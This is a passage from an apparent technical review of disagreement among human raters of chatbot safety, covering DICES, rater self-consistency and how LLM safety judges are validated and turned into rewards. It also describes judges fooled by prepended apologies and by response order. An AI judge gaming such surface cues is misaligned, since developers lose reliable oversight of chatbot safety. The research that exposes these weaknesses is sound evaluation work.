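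In all three examples, the expert label is "safe" and the raters are stricter, but over DICES as a whole the experts were much stricter than the crowd's majority. The method could not detect this pattern because it was designed to find rules that raters had and the expert lacked, and every rule is a reason to say "unsafe". Running the comparison in reverse would list the expert's reasons that raters didn't share, but it would not show whether a rater had failed to recognise, say, a coded insult or had recognised it and not minded.

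### Rules for groups of raters

Oesterling and colleagues looked for differences in values by learning a separate set of rules from the majority labels of each age, gender, education and ethnic group. In one chat, the user argues that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot responds warmly about the wonders of nature and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. The millennial group labelled this unsafe and the older group did not. One of the millennial group's rules combines a false claim, a kind reply and a change of subject, which fits this chat.

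In another chat, the chatbot suggests tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. College-educated raters as a group labelled the chat unsafe, while those with a high school education or less labelled it safe. Oddly, one condition of the rule that picks out this chat is that the chatbot refuses to answer, so a rule's wording is a poor guide to what raters objected to.

These are two of 350 chats, and majority labels can exaggerate differences between groups. If 13 of 25 people in one group and 12 of 25 in another say "unsafe", the two groups get opposite labels although their ratings barely differ.

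In the broader test, which covers all the chats, most groups had rules that picked out chats the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe. The rules explained fewer of these disagreements for Generation Z, women, White raters and college-educated raters. Oesterling and colleagues point out that these are the largest groups in their categories, so the overall majority label reflects their views more closely. They seem to have run this test on the same chats they learned the rules from, in which case the rules would match some of the disagreements automatically.

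The researchers claim no causal link between identity and opinions about safety, and warn against using group rules to predict an individual's labels. They also say that their method shows what raters disagree about but not why, so it is hard to call the group differences a matter of values. College-educated raters might object to the tea because they think chatbots should leave medicine to doctors, which is a value judgment. They might also believe that tea does nothing for a cough, which is a factual claim that a doctor could check.

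Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the smaller groups' rules to the majority's, so that a policy covers everything that any group considers harmful. This would protect people whose objections the majority outvotes. But it could only make the policy stricter. It wouldn't help a group whose ordinary speech the majority wrongly considers toxic, as has happened with African American English.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

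If a rater gives different answers to the same question on different days, at least one of those answers doesn't reflect a settled opinion. Researchers rarely check whether raters are consistent in this way. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how often raters gave the same answer when asked again.

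They then ran their own test, paying American crowd raters to label 200 items twice, two weeks apart. The items, 50 from each of four datasets, had all divided the original raters. Thirty people started and 16 finished. On posts that might be offensive, raters gave the same label both times 74.4% of the time. The average across all four tasks was 74.2%, and no rater exceeded 81.5%. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) found a similar rate, 74.5%, for hate speech.

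Comparing how often raters disagree with each other and with themselves gives a rough idea of how much disagreement comes from lasting differences between them. Two different raters gave different labels to the offensive-language posts 31.7% of the time, and the same rater changed labels 25.6% of the time. If raters had no lasting differences, the two figures would be equal, so these differences account for only about 6 of the 31.7 percentage points. The rest comes from carelessness, uncertainty or a change of mind.

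This result comes from only 16 raters and from posts on which people had already split, so it doesn't show that four-fifths of all disagreement about harm is noise. On more ordinary samples, raters give the same label again far more often. For *ToxiFrench* (2025), one person relabelled 500 French comments and matched the earlier labels 97% to 98% of the time. Members of the research team behind *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) labelled similar toxic posts consistently 86% to 91% of the time, although the paper draws no statistical conclusion from so few people. Raters seem to be less consistent on borderline cases than on clear ones, and the borderline cases are where a judge's developers most need their opinion.

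Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found similar instability in the PluriHarms ratings. Nobody in that study rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared each person's scores on pairs of prompts with nearly the same meaning. In 16.7% of cases, the two scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the 16.7% figure comes from only three pairs of prompts, and some raters may have seen a difference in meaning that the researchers didn't.

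Some raters may be inconsistent because they have no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on a long line of survey research showing that people answer questions they have never thought about, partly to be cooperative. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This instability is neither a mistake nor a difference in values. Letting raters answer "no opinion" would help by removing the pressure to invent one.

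Dropping inconsistent raters is the obvious quality control, but when Ghafouri and colleagues did this with PluriHarms, the majority label changed on 18.6% of prompts, or about 28 of the 150. The more inconsistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so dropping them made the labels stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency goes along with more permissive judgments and isn't random noise.

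However, the scale itself may produce part of this pattern. A rater who scores nearly every prompt 95 will give similar prompts similar scores, while one who uses the middle of the scale has more room to vary. A consistency filter might therefore remove careful raters who give moderate scores along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering improves the models trained on the labels. They also found that raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits hardly predicted their inconsistency, so developers can't use these traits to screen for it when recruiting.

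### How the question changes the answers

In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, raters with detailed guidelines agreed much more often than raters without them. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) also reports that raters of 400 Twitter posts agreed only moderately until they had specific criteria. Some disagreement therefore comes from unclear instructions rather than from the raters or the text.

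The answer format might also affect how much raters disagree. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label 720 items from a dataset that Anthropic had published for training chatbots to be helpful and harmless. Each item has a conversation and two possible responses. In one format, the students rated each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better response and said how much better it was. Each item had two raters, who labelled it in both formats.

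| | Rating each response | Choosing between responses |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa between the two students' scores | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Share of items on which both preferred the same response, or neither had a preference | 54% | 59% |
| Share with a large disagreement in scores | 9.8% | 13% |

Neither choices nor scores produced clearly better agreement in the table. AI developers usually collect choices because they believe people find comparing easier than scoring, but these results give little support for that.

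The two formats mostly produced large disagreements on different items. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets and chance would give roughly 0.1 to 0.15. Individual students were also inconsistent between formats. The preference implied by a student's two ratings matched their direct choice 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as an answer.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items. Their experiment can't quite show this, because no student answered in the same format twice. If people change a quarter of their answers on contested items anyway, the items on which two students disagree would change between rounds even if the format stayed the same. The students were also judging "quality", with deliberately vague instructions. The safer conclusion is that a list of contested items from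 one round of labelling, with two raters per item, is weak evidence of which items are really contested.

### Separating the causes

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that raters' self-consistency could help explain why they disagree. If raters repeat their own answers but differ from one another, the item probably divides opinion. If they don't repeat their own answers either, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters were careless. By this test, 18% of the offensive-language posts divided opinion and 30% were ambiguous or difficult.

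Two researchers with doctorates in relevant fields checked the test by reading the items and sorting them by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. Their categories had no significant relationship with the raters' agreement or consistency. But before they discussed their differences, the two researchers agreed at a kappa of only 0.26 on the offensive-language posts, so their categories were too unreliable to confirm the test even if it worked. The low kappa also shows that experts who read a contested post often can't agree on why it is contested.

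Consistency tests also can't detect when raters interpret the same word differently, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", both will pass every test. Their disagreement looks like a difference in values, although they are answering different questions.

In *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, four raters ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, yet their median harmfulness ratings ranged from 2 to 4. The raters who gave higher scores might care more about these harms or might just use higher numbers, and it is hard to tell which. When raters had to call 525 responses either harmful or safe, they disagreed on 27%, with an average kappa of 0.31. Agreement was lowest on responses that express pity (0.09) and those that ignore disabled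 people (0.18), and highest on physical harm and stereotyping.

A more direct approach is to change one thing at a time. Developers could show the lock conversation to the same rater again, then with a clearer policy, and then with the locksmith's estimate of how much the steps would help a burglar. If the rater changes the label at one of these stages, what changed at that stage indicates the probable cause. A rater who still disagrees after all three probably has different values. This would be too expensive for a whole dataset but might be affordable for the few items that matter most.

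### A chemistry answer at textbook level

The causes of disagreement are especially hard to separate for dual-use content. Suppose a user asks why a bleach label warns against mixing bleach with ammonia. The chatbot replies, as a school textbook might, that the two react to form chloramine vapour, which irritates the eyes and lungs. It adds that the vapour is more dangerous in a small room with the window shut.

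A chemistry teacher and a toxicologist at a poison centre label the reply. Both know the chemistry and agree that every statement in it is true, but the teacher labels it "safe" and the toxicologist labels it "unsafe" because they disagree on three other points.

The teacher and the toxicologist imagine different people asking the question. The teacher thinks of students and people cleaning a bathroom, while the toxicologist, who has treated victims of deliberate poisoning, thinks of poisoners.

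The teacher and the toxicologist also disagree about what is already public. The teacher says the warning is on the bottle. The toxicologist replies that the bottle only has a warning not to mix the two, and that most people have never looked up the reason.

Finally, they disagree about how much the sentence on small rooms adds. The teacher thinks it is the most useful part of the answer because it tells people to open a window, while the toxicologist thinks it is the only part that would help someone who wanted to cause an injury.

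They might put invented numbers on these opinions as follows:

| Estimate, per million people who ask | Teacher | Toxicologist |
|---|---|---|
| People who intend harm | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the sentence makes the difference for such a person | 1% | 10% |
| Extra deliberate injuries | 0.1 | 100 |
| Accidents that the sentence prevents | 200 | 50 |

Each label is reasonable given the estimates in its column. Because the estimates are multiplied together, the two specialists differ a thousandfold on deliberate injuries, although they agree on all the chemistry. Knowledge of chemistry can't show who is right, but the company's records might help by giving some information about who asks such questions, and an experiment could test how much the extra sentence adds to what people know.

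Now suppose this evidence leads both specialists to expect 30 extra deliberate injuries and 50 prevented accidents. The teacher counts all injuries equally and still chooses "safe". The toxicologist thinks a deliberate poisoning is twice as bad as an accident, so she counts the harm as 60 against a benefit of 50 and still chooses "unsafe". They now disagree about values, and more evidence won't end the disagreement.

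A clearer policy could settle the label at any stage, for instance by allowing anything in a standard school textbook. Both specialists could then apply the policy and agree. But the people who wrote it would have sided with the teacher on how to weigh the injuries, whether or not they realised it.

### How often specialists agree

The best recent evidence, which comes from mental health, casts doubt on the idea that specialists' knowledge makes their labels more consistent than the public's. Most of this evidence uses the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items rather than from the raters or chance. A value of 1 means the raters agree perfectly.

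In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of how concerning a chatbot's replies were in simulated conversations. The correlation between two clinicians' ratings of the same reply was 0.41, and the intraclass correlation was 0.31. In DICES, where members of the public gave the verdicts, differences between chats accounted for about 32% of the variation. The materials and scales differ too much for an exact comparison, but the clinicians don't look any more consistent than the public.

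Agreement was lower still among the three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), who rated 360 AI responses to mental-health messages. Their intraclass correlations ran from 0.087 to 0.295, although all three had trained in the United States and took part in an extensive calibration session before rating. The paper attributes the low agreement to "principled disagreement" between clinical frameworks, and says that better calibration would not remove it.

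Different frameworks are a plausible cause of the psychiatrists' disagreement. For example, one may think a chatbot should comfort someone, while another thinks it should send them to a doctor. But each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study couldn't measure how consistent each psychiatrist's own ratings were. Some of their apparent disagreement over principle may be the same inconsistency that Abercrombie and colleagues found in crowd raters.

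A low intraclass correlation can also mean that the items were too alike. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counselling sessions in Japanese for quality rather than harm. Their intraclass correlations were 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five scales and only 0.03 on the fifth. The simulated clients were so compliant that the AI counsellors had few chances to show the skill measured by the fifth scale, so the experts saw little difference between sessions. Averaging several experts' ratings helps because their individual quirks partly cancel out. If one expert's reliability is 0.20 to 0.26, the average of eight to ten experts should have a reliability of about 0.67 to 0.78, so a developer who relies on a single specialist for each expert label gets much less reliable labels.

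None of these studies covers dual-use answers. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a paper on the balance between usefulness and risk in biology assistants, cites two benchmarks from the same year on refusals of biology requests, but no known study directly measures how often specialists agree about dual-use answers. Specialists may disagree more sharply about these answers than about others, because labeling them requires guessing strangers' intentions, which no specialist training covers. The opposite is also possible, since chemists share textbooks, hazard classifications and laboratory rules, and may agree with one another more than psychiatrists from different schools of treatment do.

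## What a judge's accuracy means when labels are split

A judge's accuracy depends on whose labels its developers score it against. In DICES, the expert label and the crowd's majority label differed on 34% of the chats. A judge that always matched one of these labels would therefore be only 66% accurate when scored against the other.

### One judge, two scores

The table also includes a program that always prints "safe". Its two scores are based on the earlier assumption that the experts called half of the chats unsafe, which means the crowd's majority called 24% unsafe.

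| Judge | Accuracy against the expert | Accuracy against the crowd's majority |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the crowd's majority | 66% | 100% |
| Copies the expert | 100% | 66% |
| Always says "safe" | 50% | 76% |

The program that never finds harm scores 10 points higher against the crowd's labels than a perfect copy of Google's specialists does. A developer who had only the crowd's labels would pick the useless program.

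No judge can do very well against both references. On the 66% of chats where the two labels match, a judge can agree with both, but on the other 34% it can agree with only one. Its two accuracy scores therefore add up to at most 166 percentage points, so a judge that is 90% accurate against the expert can't be more than 76% accurate against the crowd.

A developer who publishes an accuracy figure should therefore say who the labellers were, what question they answered, how their answers became one label and which items the developer left out. Leaving out items can raise the score, as leaving out the neutral verdicts probably did in *MHSafeEval*.

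*Annotation Alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared GPT-4's safety ratings of the 350 DICES chats with those of 112 people. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the people's average rating, while the median rater's correlation with that average was 0.51, so GPT-4 matched the average more closely than most of the raters did.

Correlation doesn't measure overall strictness, so GPT-4 could have had the same score while flagging far more or far fewer chats than the raters did. GPT-4 is long out of date, but few later validations have had close to 112 raters per item.

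### What recent validations measured

The validations below had at most three raters per item, and the task given to raters and judges differed between studies. In Li and colleagues' *Chain of Risk*, they scored chatbots' reasoning and answers under twenty safety principles. In *EUDAIMONIA*, a benchmark of chatbots' social behaviour, they decided whether a response broke one particular rule, such as the rule against flattery. In *IndicSafe*, they sorted responses in 12 South Asian languages into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. In *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), people and 11 AI judges decided which of two responses was safer, with "tie" as a third option.

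| Validation | Sample | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, reasoning | 80 samples across both stages, 20 scores each | Kappa 0.71 | Kappa 0.62 |
| Li and colleagues, answers | Same 80 samples | Kappa 0.74 | Kappa 0.68 |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, first study | 90 responses | Kappa 0.71 | Kappa 0.76 |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, second study | 180 responses, 20 for each of nine rules | Kappa 0.65 | Kappa 0.73 |
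| *IndicSafe* | 3,000 responses | Kappa 0.64 | Kappa 0.67 |
| Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant | 2,303 pairs of responses | 62% to 71% raw agreement | 97%, for one category only |

In the first five rows, the judge is close to the human level, a little above it in *Chain of Risk* and a little below it elsewhere. Some of these differences are too small to interpret. In the first *EUDAIMONIA* study, for example, two people agreed on 88.9% of responses and the judge agreed with a person on 86.7%. With 90 responses, the margin of error on the human figure alone is about 6.5 points.

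Kappas broken down by prompt type and language vary more than the averages. In *IndicSafe*, the kappa between GPT-4o and the raters was 0.71 for prompts that request harmful instructions and 0.56 for prompts written to be ambiguous. It was 0.69 in Hindi and 0.57 in Nepali. Giving partial credit for near misses, such as when one label was "ambiguous" and the other "unsafe", raised the kappa from 0.56 to 0.61 for ambiguous prompts and from 0.59 to 0.71 for misinformation, but did not raise it for harmful instructions. Near misses were therefore common among the disagreements about misinformation and less common among those about harmful instructions.

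The instructions may also have contributed. The *IndicSafe* guidelines told raters to choose "unsafe" if a response felt 60/40 unsafe, and the judge's prompt has no such rule.

A larger mismatch probably lowered the scores in *Safer or Luckier?*. When two responses were equally safe, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant encouraged their raters to pick the higher-quality one and call a tie only if the two were very similar, but told the judges to call a tie. A judge and a rater could therefore disagree on such a pair even if both followed their instructions. The raters also received training and a detailed rubric that the judges did not.

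No single judge in that study agreed with people on more than 59% of the self-harm pairs, while the best reached 78% on child sexual abuse material. The self-harm pairs might have divided people too, or the judges might have been bad at them. It is hard to say why the self-harm figure was so much lower, because the study reports how often people agreed with each other only for child sexual abuse material. It also has only 108 self-harm pairs, so the margin of error is about nine points.

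When human agreement is reported for each kind of harm, it can rule out split labels as the reason for a judge's low accuracy. In the second *EUDAIMONIA* study, people agreed 95% of the time on whether a response used a tactic to prolong the conversation, and GPT-5.4 agreed with them 57.5% of the time, a kappa of 0.18. Split labels can't explain that result because people rarely disagreed. The researchers had refined the wording of the rules until the verdicts of a different judge, Claude Opus 4.6, matched their own reading, and GPT-5.4 may have interpreted that wording differently.

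### How much of the score comes from easy items

The mix of items in a test can raise a judge's overall agreement with people. Half of the pairs in *Safer or Luckier?* concern child sexual abuse material, the category on which most judges did best. Llama 3 70B, one of the two judges with the highest agreement, matched people on 71% of all pairs, but the unweighted average of its five category scores is 65%.

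Kappa doesn't remove this effect, because it corrects for how common each label is, not for how easy the items are. In *Chain of Risk*, for example, each sample received a score under all twenty principles, though most principles are irrelevant to most samples. A request for help poisoning someone has nothing to do with software piracy or elections, so almost any reader would give it the lowest score on those.

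Suppose two labellers score 80 samples on 20 principles, 16 of which are irrelevant to any given sample. They always agree that the scores on irrelevant principles are not unsafe. Each labeller calls half of the other 320 scores unsafe, and they agree on 75% of those 320.

| Scores | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant principles only (320) | 75% | 50% | 0.50 |
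| All principles (1,600) | 95% | 82% | 0.72 |

The labellers are no better at the difficult decisions in the bottom row than at those in the top row. These numbers are invented, but Li and colleagues pooled all 1,600 scores, so the kappa on the principles that mattered to each sample may be well below the 0.74 they reported.

Pooling also raises people's agreement with each other, so comparing the judge with people remains reasonable, but the gap between the judge's kappa and theirs shrinks. If the judge agreed with people on 70% of the relevant scores, its kappa on those scores would be 0.40, which is 0.10 below the kappa between people. Over all 1,600 scores, the gap would be less than 0.06.

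Easy items probably don't explain most of the agreement in *EUDAIMONIA*. Its raters checked each response against a single rule that the prompt was likely to push a chatbot toward breaking, and the kappa was still 0.65 to 0.71. But on the rule against deferring to users who are wrong, kappa was 0.42 between the judge and people and 0.57 among people. Developers could show how a judge does on difficult items by reporting its score separately for items where raters were unanimous and items where they split.

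### Agreement for the wrong reasons

A judge can also match people's labels by detecting a feature that often appears in safe responses but doesn't make them safe. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give the example of a test set in which 80% of the safe responses include an apology. A judge that had learned only to look for "I'm sorry" would do well on it.

To test this, they copied each response, put an apology in front of the copy and left the rest unchanged, including any harmful content. They then asked the judges which version was safer. The correct answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always chose the version with the apology. Command R Plus almost always called a tie, but it had the joint-lowest agreement with people, at 62% against GPT-4 Turbo's 67%. A developer choosing between the two on agreement alone would have picked GPT-4 Turbo, the judge more easily swayed by an apology.

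The order of the responses mattered too. In a more realistic test that compared the outputs of two models, swapping the order shifted one model's win rate by up to 29 points. All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may resist these cues better, but an agreement score on an ordinary test set wouldn't show whether they do.

The labels may also measure something other than danger. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 chatbot outputs by how far the model had complied with a harmful request, whether or not the content would work, so malicious code that doesn't run could still count as harmful. An automated judge had already flagged every output as harmful, but the labellers gave the lowest score, which meant an outright refusal, more often than any other. The accuracy of other judges on this set often fell close to chance.

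This is a poor result, but it concerns willingness to comply, and only on outputs that one judge had already flagged. If a judge recognised that instructions were useless and passed them, that would be an error under these labels. The labels also couldn't settle the teacher and the toxicologist's argument about the bleach answer, because they disagreed about how many people would get hurt.

### How far judges agree with each other

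Some developers use several judges instead of human labels. Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave six judges 300 requests for advice or automated decisions in regulated fields, such as estimating someone's credit score. Each judge sorted the requests into safe, dual-use and unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 14% as dual-use and Gemma 3 marked 59%. The share marked safe ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 to 81% for Llama 3.3.

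The judges also disagreed about the chatbot's responses to these requests. In English, they gave the same safety verdict 74% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. On responses to requests about violence and other overt harms, they gave the same verdict 92% of the time, and alpha was 0.60.

One judge's standard seems to explain much of the disagreement about advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. GPT-4o mini, which had also written the responses, gave them all the same verdict. Most judges' verdicts were fairly stable when the same responses appeared in other languages, at least in raw agreement, so the judges seem to resemble the strict and lenient human raters in DICES. A majority vote among such judges would depend on which models the developer included.

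In *Safer or Luckier?*, voting also didn't make judges much more accurate. A panel of the five larger models matched people 71% of the time, the same as the best single judge. A panel of three, picked so that their biases would offset each other, was less affected by superficial changes, but apologies and the order of responses still influenced it.

Judges that disagree on individual items can still rank chatbots in almost the same order. *EUDAIMONIA* had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro label the same 89,866 combinations of response and rule. Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.49 to 0.72, but every pair of their chatbot rankings had a correlation of at least 0.96.

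The rates were less stable than the rankings. As a judge, GPT-5.4 was stricter than Claude Opus 4.6 on every chatbot, by 2 to 13 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 broke the rules in 28.5% of checks according to Claude Opus 4.6, and in 41.2% according to GPT-5.4. The rankings matched partly because the chatbots' violation rates varied so widely, from 14% to over 60%. Chatbots with similar rates can change places from one judge to another. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better than GPT-5.4 according to two of the judges and slightly worse according to the third, which was GPT-5.4 itself.

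A judge can therefore be accurate enough to rank chatbots in a benchmark but not to use in a filter. A violation rate should be published with the name of the judge, just as an accuracy figure should be published with the reference labels used to calculate it.

### Leaving one rater out

Because a majority is less noisy than one person, a fair comparison scores the judge and a person against the same reference. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, did this for a judge that rated how far chatbots exploited or encouraged vulnerable users. The three researchers rated 150 responses from 1 to 5 without seeing the judge's scores, and then followed these steps:

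1. Set one rater aside and average the ratings of the other two.
2. Measure how well the rater set aside agrees with that average.
3. Measure how well the judge agrees with the same average.
4. Repeat with each of the other raters set aside, and compare the results.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.786 for the judge and 0.807 for the people. The rank correlation, which measures only whether two sets of ratings put the responses in the same order, was 0.831 for the judge and 0.822 for the people. The judge scored lower than the people only on alpha because it ordered the responses as they did but tended to rate them as less harmful in two of the three settings. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore used the judge to track changes during training and warned against relying on its absolute scores.

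The researchers did the rating themselves and presumably shared an understanding of the scale, so outside raters might have agreed less. The researchers also chose responses that covered a wide range of the judge's scores, which makes agreement easier for both the raters and the judge.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned the same idea into a significance test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. For each item, the developer leaves out one rater and measures how closely that rater and the judge each match the remaining raters. With yes-or-no labels, closeness can be the share of the remaining raters who gave the same answer. The developer then calculates two numbers:

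ρ(judge) = share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the rater

ρ(rater) = share of items on which the rater is at least as close as the judge

Ties count towards both. The judge wins against that rater if ρ(judge) is greater than ρ(rater) − ε by a statistically significant margin. The test includes the allowance ε because a judge is cheaper than a person and may be worth using even if it is slightly worse. The developer repeats the test for every rater, correcting for multiple tests, and the judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

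Suppose that on 100 conversations, the judge is closer than one rater on 10, the rater is closer on 16 and they tie on 74. Then ρ(judge) is 0.84 and ρ(rater) is 0.90, so the judge is behind by 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.05. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance ε of 0.1 for crowd raters and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. The judge wins easily at 0.2 but doesn't win at 0.1, because the true gap could plausibly be more than 0.1.

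Choosing ε therefore means deciding how much quality to give up for a lower price. A developer could also pass the test by recruiting bad raters. If the raters answered at random, a judge that also answered at random would match the panel as well as any of them did, and would pass with enough items. The result is therefore useful only alongside evidence that the raters are reliable.

### Removing raters' noise

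A judge shouldn't be penalized for failing to predict a rater's accidental error. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, proposed estimating how often raters contradict themselves, removing that noise from the labels, and scoring the classifier against the stable opinions that remain.

For yes-or-no labels, a simplified version takes one line. Suppose each rater has a stable opinion about an item but gives the opposite answer with probability *f*. If a share *q* of raters really consider the item unsafe, the share who say so will be *p* = *q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)*f*. Solving for *q* gives:

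*q* = (*p* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*)

A rater who labels an item twice will contradict himself with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*). In the test by Abercrombie and colleagues, raters changed 25.6% of their labels on contested offensive-language posts, which implies an *f* of about 0.15. For three conversations that the majority called safe, the correction works like this:

| Raters who said "unsafe" | Estimated stable share | A "safe" verdict matches the majority label | A "safe" verdict matches stable opinions |
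|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | Yes | 93% |
| 30% | 21% | Yes | 79% |
| 40% | 36% | Yes | 64% |

The judge matches the majority label on all three, but on the last it contradicts more than a third of the raters' settled opinions. Gordon and colleagues found that the same kind of correction could greatly lower published results. One classifier of toxic comments fell from 0.95 to 0.73 on ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one.

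The result depends on a good estimate of *f*, and raters seem to slip more on contested items than on clear ones. If a developer used *f* = 0.15 for a clear conversation that 10% of raters called unsafe, the estimated stable share would be negative. Rounding it up to zero would discard dissent that might be genuine.

### Scoring the predicted split

If a judge reports the share of people who would call a conversation unsafe, its developers can score the share directly. A common method is to take the squared difference between the judge's prediction *q* and each rater's answer, with 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", and average over the raters. The average always equals:

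(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the actual unsafe share. The second term depends only on the raters, so a judge can improve its score only by predicting a share closer to *p*. For the lock conversation, where *p* is 0.4, three judges might do as follows:

| Predicted share | Verdict implied | Against the majority label | (*q* − *p*)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Safe | Right | 0 |
| 0.1 | Safe | Right | 0.09 |
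| 0.6 | Unsafe | Wrong | 0.04 |

Accuracy against the majority label ranks the judge that predicted 0.1 above the one that predicted 0.6, even though the 0.1 prediction was further from the actual split.

Small panels limit this method too. If 40% of the population would call the conversation unsafe, the share in a random panel of five will typically differ from 40%, giving even a perfect judge an average squared error of 0.048, more than the 0.04 in the bottom row. With 104 raters, the error would be about 0.002. The same noise affects all judges scored on the same panel, so a developer can still compare them over many conversations, but a single judge's score is hard to interpret.

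Developers also check calibration. For example, they check whether about 40% of raters called conversations unsafe when the judge predicted about 40%. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a judge that predicted 33% for every chat in DICES would be almost perfectly calibrated overall but wouldn't distinguish one chat from another.

### Accuracy by group

An overall score can hide a judge's poor performance for some people. Accuracy by group is the share of items on which the judge gave the same answer as a rater, averaged over the raters in the group. A judge that matches four-fifths of a population 84% of the time and the remaining fifth 64% of the time has an overall score of 80%.

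A judge can have lower accuracy for one group without being biased against it, because any judge will match a group less often if its members disagree more with each other. Developers can use the leave-one-out procedure within each group to check whether the judge matches the group worse than its own members do.

As with comparisons of strictness, the number of raters is the main obstacle. If raters' match rates with the judge have a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between two groups of 25 raters has a margin of error of almost seven points. Movva and colleagues had this problem with GPT-4 and concluded that DICES was too small to tell whether GPT-4 matched some combinations of race and gender better than others, and that people within the same group varied widely in how well GPT-4 matched them. They also found that GPT-4 could not predict which chats one group would consider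 more unsafe than another group would, so having it imitate a group would not have solved the problem.

### Cross-rater reliability

Raw kappas for different kinds of harm are hard to compare because people's own agreement varies so much. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, offer a correction for comparing two sets of labels. The first step is a relative of kappa that takes one label from each set:

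κₓ = 1 − (observed disagreement between the sets) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The second step divides the result by the square root of the two sets' own reliabilities multiplied together:

normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(reliability of set A × reliability of set B)

A value near 1 means that the two sets disagree about as much as expected from the inconsistency within each set. The table applies the second step to three rules in *EUDAIMONIA*, using ordinary kappas in place of κₓ and assuming that the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, always gives the same verdict on the same case.

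| Rule against | People with each other | Judge with people | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying "we" as if human | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Fake hesitation and overly casual speech | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Flattery | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

On raw kappa, the judge looks better at spotting "we" than fake hesitation. After the correction the order reverses, because people agreed much less about fake hesitation and the judge did nearly as well as their labels allowed. Even then, the judge still has trouble with flattery. Each row is based on only 20 responses, so the corrected figures are rough.

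The assumption about the judge is also only approximately true. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran their judges twice at the setting that should make their answers repeatable, and GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts. Allowing for these changes would raise the normalised values slightly. A judge with a value close to 1 can still share a mistake with every rater, such as not knowing the slang term for a drug.

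## Turning split labels into a training signal

A developer can publish the raters' split next to a judge's accuracy, but training a chatbot on the judge's scores requires one number for each reply, so someone has to decide how to turn the split into that number.

### From a label to a reward

The process usually has four steps:

1. Raters label a sample of replies as safe or unsafe.
2. Developers train a judge to predict those labels from the text.
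3. The chatbot writes new replies, and the judge gives each one a harm score from 0 to 1.
4. Developers subtract the harm score from a usefulness score to get the reward, then adjust the chatbot so that replies with higher rewards become more likely.

Raters never see most of the replies that shape the chatbot. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a reward model (any model that learns to score replies from human feedback) must generalise to new replies, to new prompts, and from the raters to the wider population.

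Suppose the chatbot gives the locked-out man a fuller answer than before, with a usefulness score of 0.7. Half of the raters have been burgled, and 90% of them call the reply unsafe, compared with 30% of the other half. The unsafe share is therefore 0.6. A refusal scores 0 for both usefulness and harm, so its reward is 0. Training favours the reply over a refusal only if the reply's reward is above 0.

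| How the developers combine the raters | Harm label | Reward | How often the trained chatbot gives the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1 | −0.3 | 5% |
| Soft label (the unsafe share) | 0.6 | +0.1 | 73% |
| Stricter group's rate | 0.9 | −0.2 | 12% |
| More lenient group's rate | 0.3 | +0.4 | 98% |

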